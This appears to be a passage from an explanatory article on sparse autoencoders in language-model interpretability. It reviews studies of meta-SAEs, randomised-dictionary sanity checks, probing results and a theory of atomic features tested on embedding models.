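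"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually reduced the smaller SAE's error if the latent's cosine similarity with every latent already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 met this threshold when compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all 657 cut the squared error by almost 10%, so the smallest SAE was incomplete as well as coarse.

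The other latents were mostly finer versions of existing ones, but some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. To see whether these were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions in one SAE's dictionary instead of on a network's activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE.

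This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be divided into parts, but weaker evidence that the network uses those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues did not claim to have found the right units and were unsure whether such units exist. They advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

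### Dictionaries with random parts

Disagreement between dictionaries would matter less if standard tests could identify the good ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined whether they can by making parts of the SAE random. It kept the language model fully trained, unlike the studies of randomly initialized transformers.

The paper begins with synthetic data whose features are much harder to recover than those in the data Sharkey and colleagues used in 2022. It has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension compared with two in the earlier data, and about 20 are active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 70% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across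 a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. It closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

When some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. They mainly found the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction.

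The researchers then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the dictionary's directions stayed at random values while the encoder learned as usual. In the second, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the dictionary. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents.

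| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with a known property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts stay the same, such as Parisians speaking French. In an automated test of the latents' descriptions, fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.87.

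Probing accuracy fell only from 0.72 with learned directions to 0.69 with random ones. Chance level was 0.50, so the random directions achieved 87% of the improvement over chance. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track sentiment or a news topic by luck. The editing score was even less informative at layer 19, where every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

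The paper's summary overstates the match, because it compares trained SAEs with whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline in the table matched the trained SAE on every test. Across the models and layers in the paper's main comparison, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 cases, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

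The baselines are also not fully random. In the first two, the encoder was still trained, and the probing and description tests depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one of the network's features. We saw that a latent with this much overlap could pass an ablation test in Anthropic's one-layer transformer.

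However, the scores fell only slightly when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves only about 0.31 of the length free. Probing accuracy dropped from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. A dictionary whose directions are mostly arbitrary can therefore do well on these tests, so good results are weak evidence that the directions are the network's features.

The version with random encoder weights is the hardest test of the descriptions, because what activates each latent is largely random. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore makes latents more readable, but it doesn't necessarily make them match the network's variables. The researchers presented their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

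### Probes and altered inputs

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets and found that probes on latents brought no consistent gain over simpler probes, even when training data were scarce or mislabelled. After getting a similar result on detecting harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they would give SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as one of their tools. Sam Marks, who led the work on removing gender from a classifier, objected that even a perfect decomposition of the activation vectors might not make probes generalise better.

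Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to an input can alter which latents are active while the language model's own activations change little.

### A theory with one correct dictionary

SAEs could disagree with each other even if a network has a definite set of features. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out a theory in which such a set exists and SAEs recover only part of it. The theory rests on a single postulate:

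f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the vector that a model computes for the text x, and a₁ to a_M are fixed directions of length one. The coefficients are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any text. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic. The postulate is a strict version of the existence claim, because it requires the sum to equal the vector exactly.

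It also limits how much the directions can overlap. For any list v of coefficients with at most 2K nonzero entries, the vector built from v must be at least γ times as long as v, where γ is a fixed positive number. Two different codes with K active features each can differ in at most 2K places, so this condition prevents them from producing the same vector. The pentagon of Elhage and colleagues violates the condition because different sets of its features can produce the same vector.

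Suppose that a rival dictionary obeys the same limit on overlap and also rebuilds every vector exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the features occur in enough different combinations:

- The rival cannot manage with fewer than K active latents per text.
- If it has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M directions, some text needs at least 2K active latents.

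Earlier theorems compared only dictionaries with the same M and K. The new theorem rules out a smaller dictionary that is only slightly less sparse.

The condition about combinations, called richness, is very demanding. It requires every set of K features to occur together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting combinations. If K is 2, red and triangle must occur together in infinitely many proportions, and so must red and blue.

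The example of colours and shapes fails this condition, because nothing in it is both red and blue and the strengths never vary. This allows a dictionary of four combinations to rebuild every vector with one active latent instead of two, which the theorem would rule out if the condition held. Real text probably fails the condition too, since many topics never appear together. No model with a maximum input length can strictly satisfy it when K is at least 2, because the model has only finitely many possible inputs. Real models can therefore at best approximate the ideal case that the theorem describes.

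Peng and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They add that one might even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

### Why SAEs would recover only some features

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than a network has features, and they don't rebuild vectors exactly. The theory's second main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active. If an SAE with m latents uses the right K and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every feature for which

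pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. SAEs trained on two different collections of text should share the features that are common in both.

Peng and colleagues compare this to building a small vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word for the pair, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own, so separate words work better if the two sometimes occur apart. The proof similarly requires that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. It also assumes that exactly K features are active in every text and that their strengths vary widely.

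The guarantee covers few latents. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the sum on the right is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee covers only the first √(m/C) features. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, that is 64 features even if C is as low as 1. SAEs recovered many more features in the paper's simulations, but the theory does not predict how many a real SAE should recover.

### Three tests on embedding models

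Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines and other programs can compare with other texts' vectors. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors from about 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. These matches used the same lenient threshold as Paulo and Belrose, a cosine similarity of 0.7, but applied it only to the dictionary's directions. When Peng and colleagues instead required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, 60% and 66% of the latents had a match in all five. This check is useful because it would reject the match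 between "red" and "red triangle", whose activations have a correlation of only 0.58 if all four combinations are equally common.

The Gemini results also confirm that SAEs depend on their seeds. Two SAEs with 512 latents matched on 92% of them, but the share fell to 87% at 4,096 latents and 54% at 32,768. The number of matched latents still rose, from 470 to almost 18,000. Under the theory, larger dictionaries include more of the rare features, which SAEs recover less reliably. More common latents were indeed more likely to recur across seeds. But any method that learns frequent patterns first would probably show the same trend, so it is not evidence for this theory in particular.

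The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different text share latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five text collections, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections. Principal components matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%, so the agreement doesn't come only from similar data. Peng and colleagues also compared the largest SAEs across the two models and found that about 11,000 latents, 8% of each dictionary, had closely matching activations.

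Splitting and absorption can remove a broad latent, such as "starts with a", as a dictionary grows. The theory's third prediction is that the broad latent will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and narrower latents, such as "starts with ab". The table shows how often the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on four groups of such words in Gemini.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
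|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, three narrower latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words instead. The largest SAE had both those narrower latents and a broad one. Peng and colleagues also measured recovery for word prefixes, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, average recovery was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

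However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents per text, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues trained the smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. So the broad latent had vanished because the codes were too sparse, and restoring it did not require a larger dictionary. This supports the argument in *Sparse but Wrong* that the choice of L0 matters, but it makes the table weaker evidence about dictionary size.

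One assumption of the theorem behind this prediction also rules out absorption. In the earlier example, part of the activation of the "starts with S" latent could shift to the "short" latent because both features always had a strength of 1. Peng and colleagues assume that the narrow feature can be much stronger than the broad one. The broad latent would then sometimes need a negative activation, which SAEs don't allow. If broad features are always at least as strong as the narrow ones within them, absorption remains possible.

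Peng and colleagues explain many of the odd latents in small SAEs as mixtures of atomic features. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They rebuilt its direction from latents in their largest SAE, which they used as stand-ins for the atomic features. Leask and colleagues had done the opposite, rebuilding latents from a large SAE out of parts that resembled the latents of a small one. If sums of latents from a small SAE can approximate the latents of a large one, and vice versa, those sums do not show which SAE contains the network's own units.

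The theory concerns which sparse codes can rebuild a model's vectors, not whether the model uses the latents. None of the three tests involved changing a latent to see how the model responded. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer computes with it. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the predictions on residual streams, where later layers do compute with the vectors.
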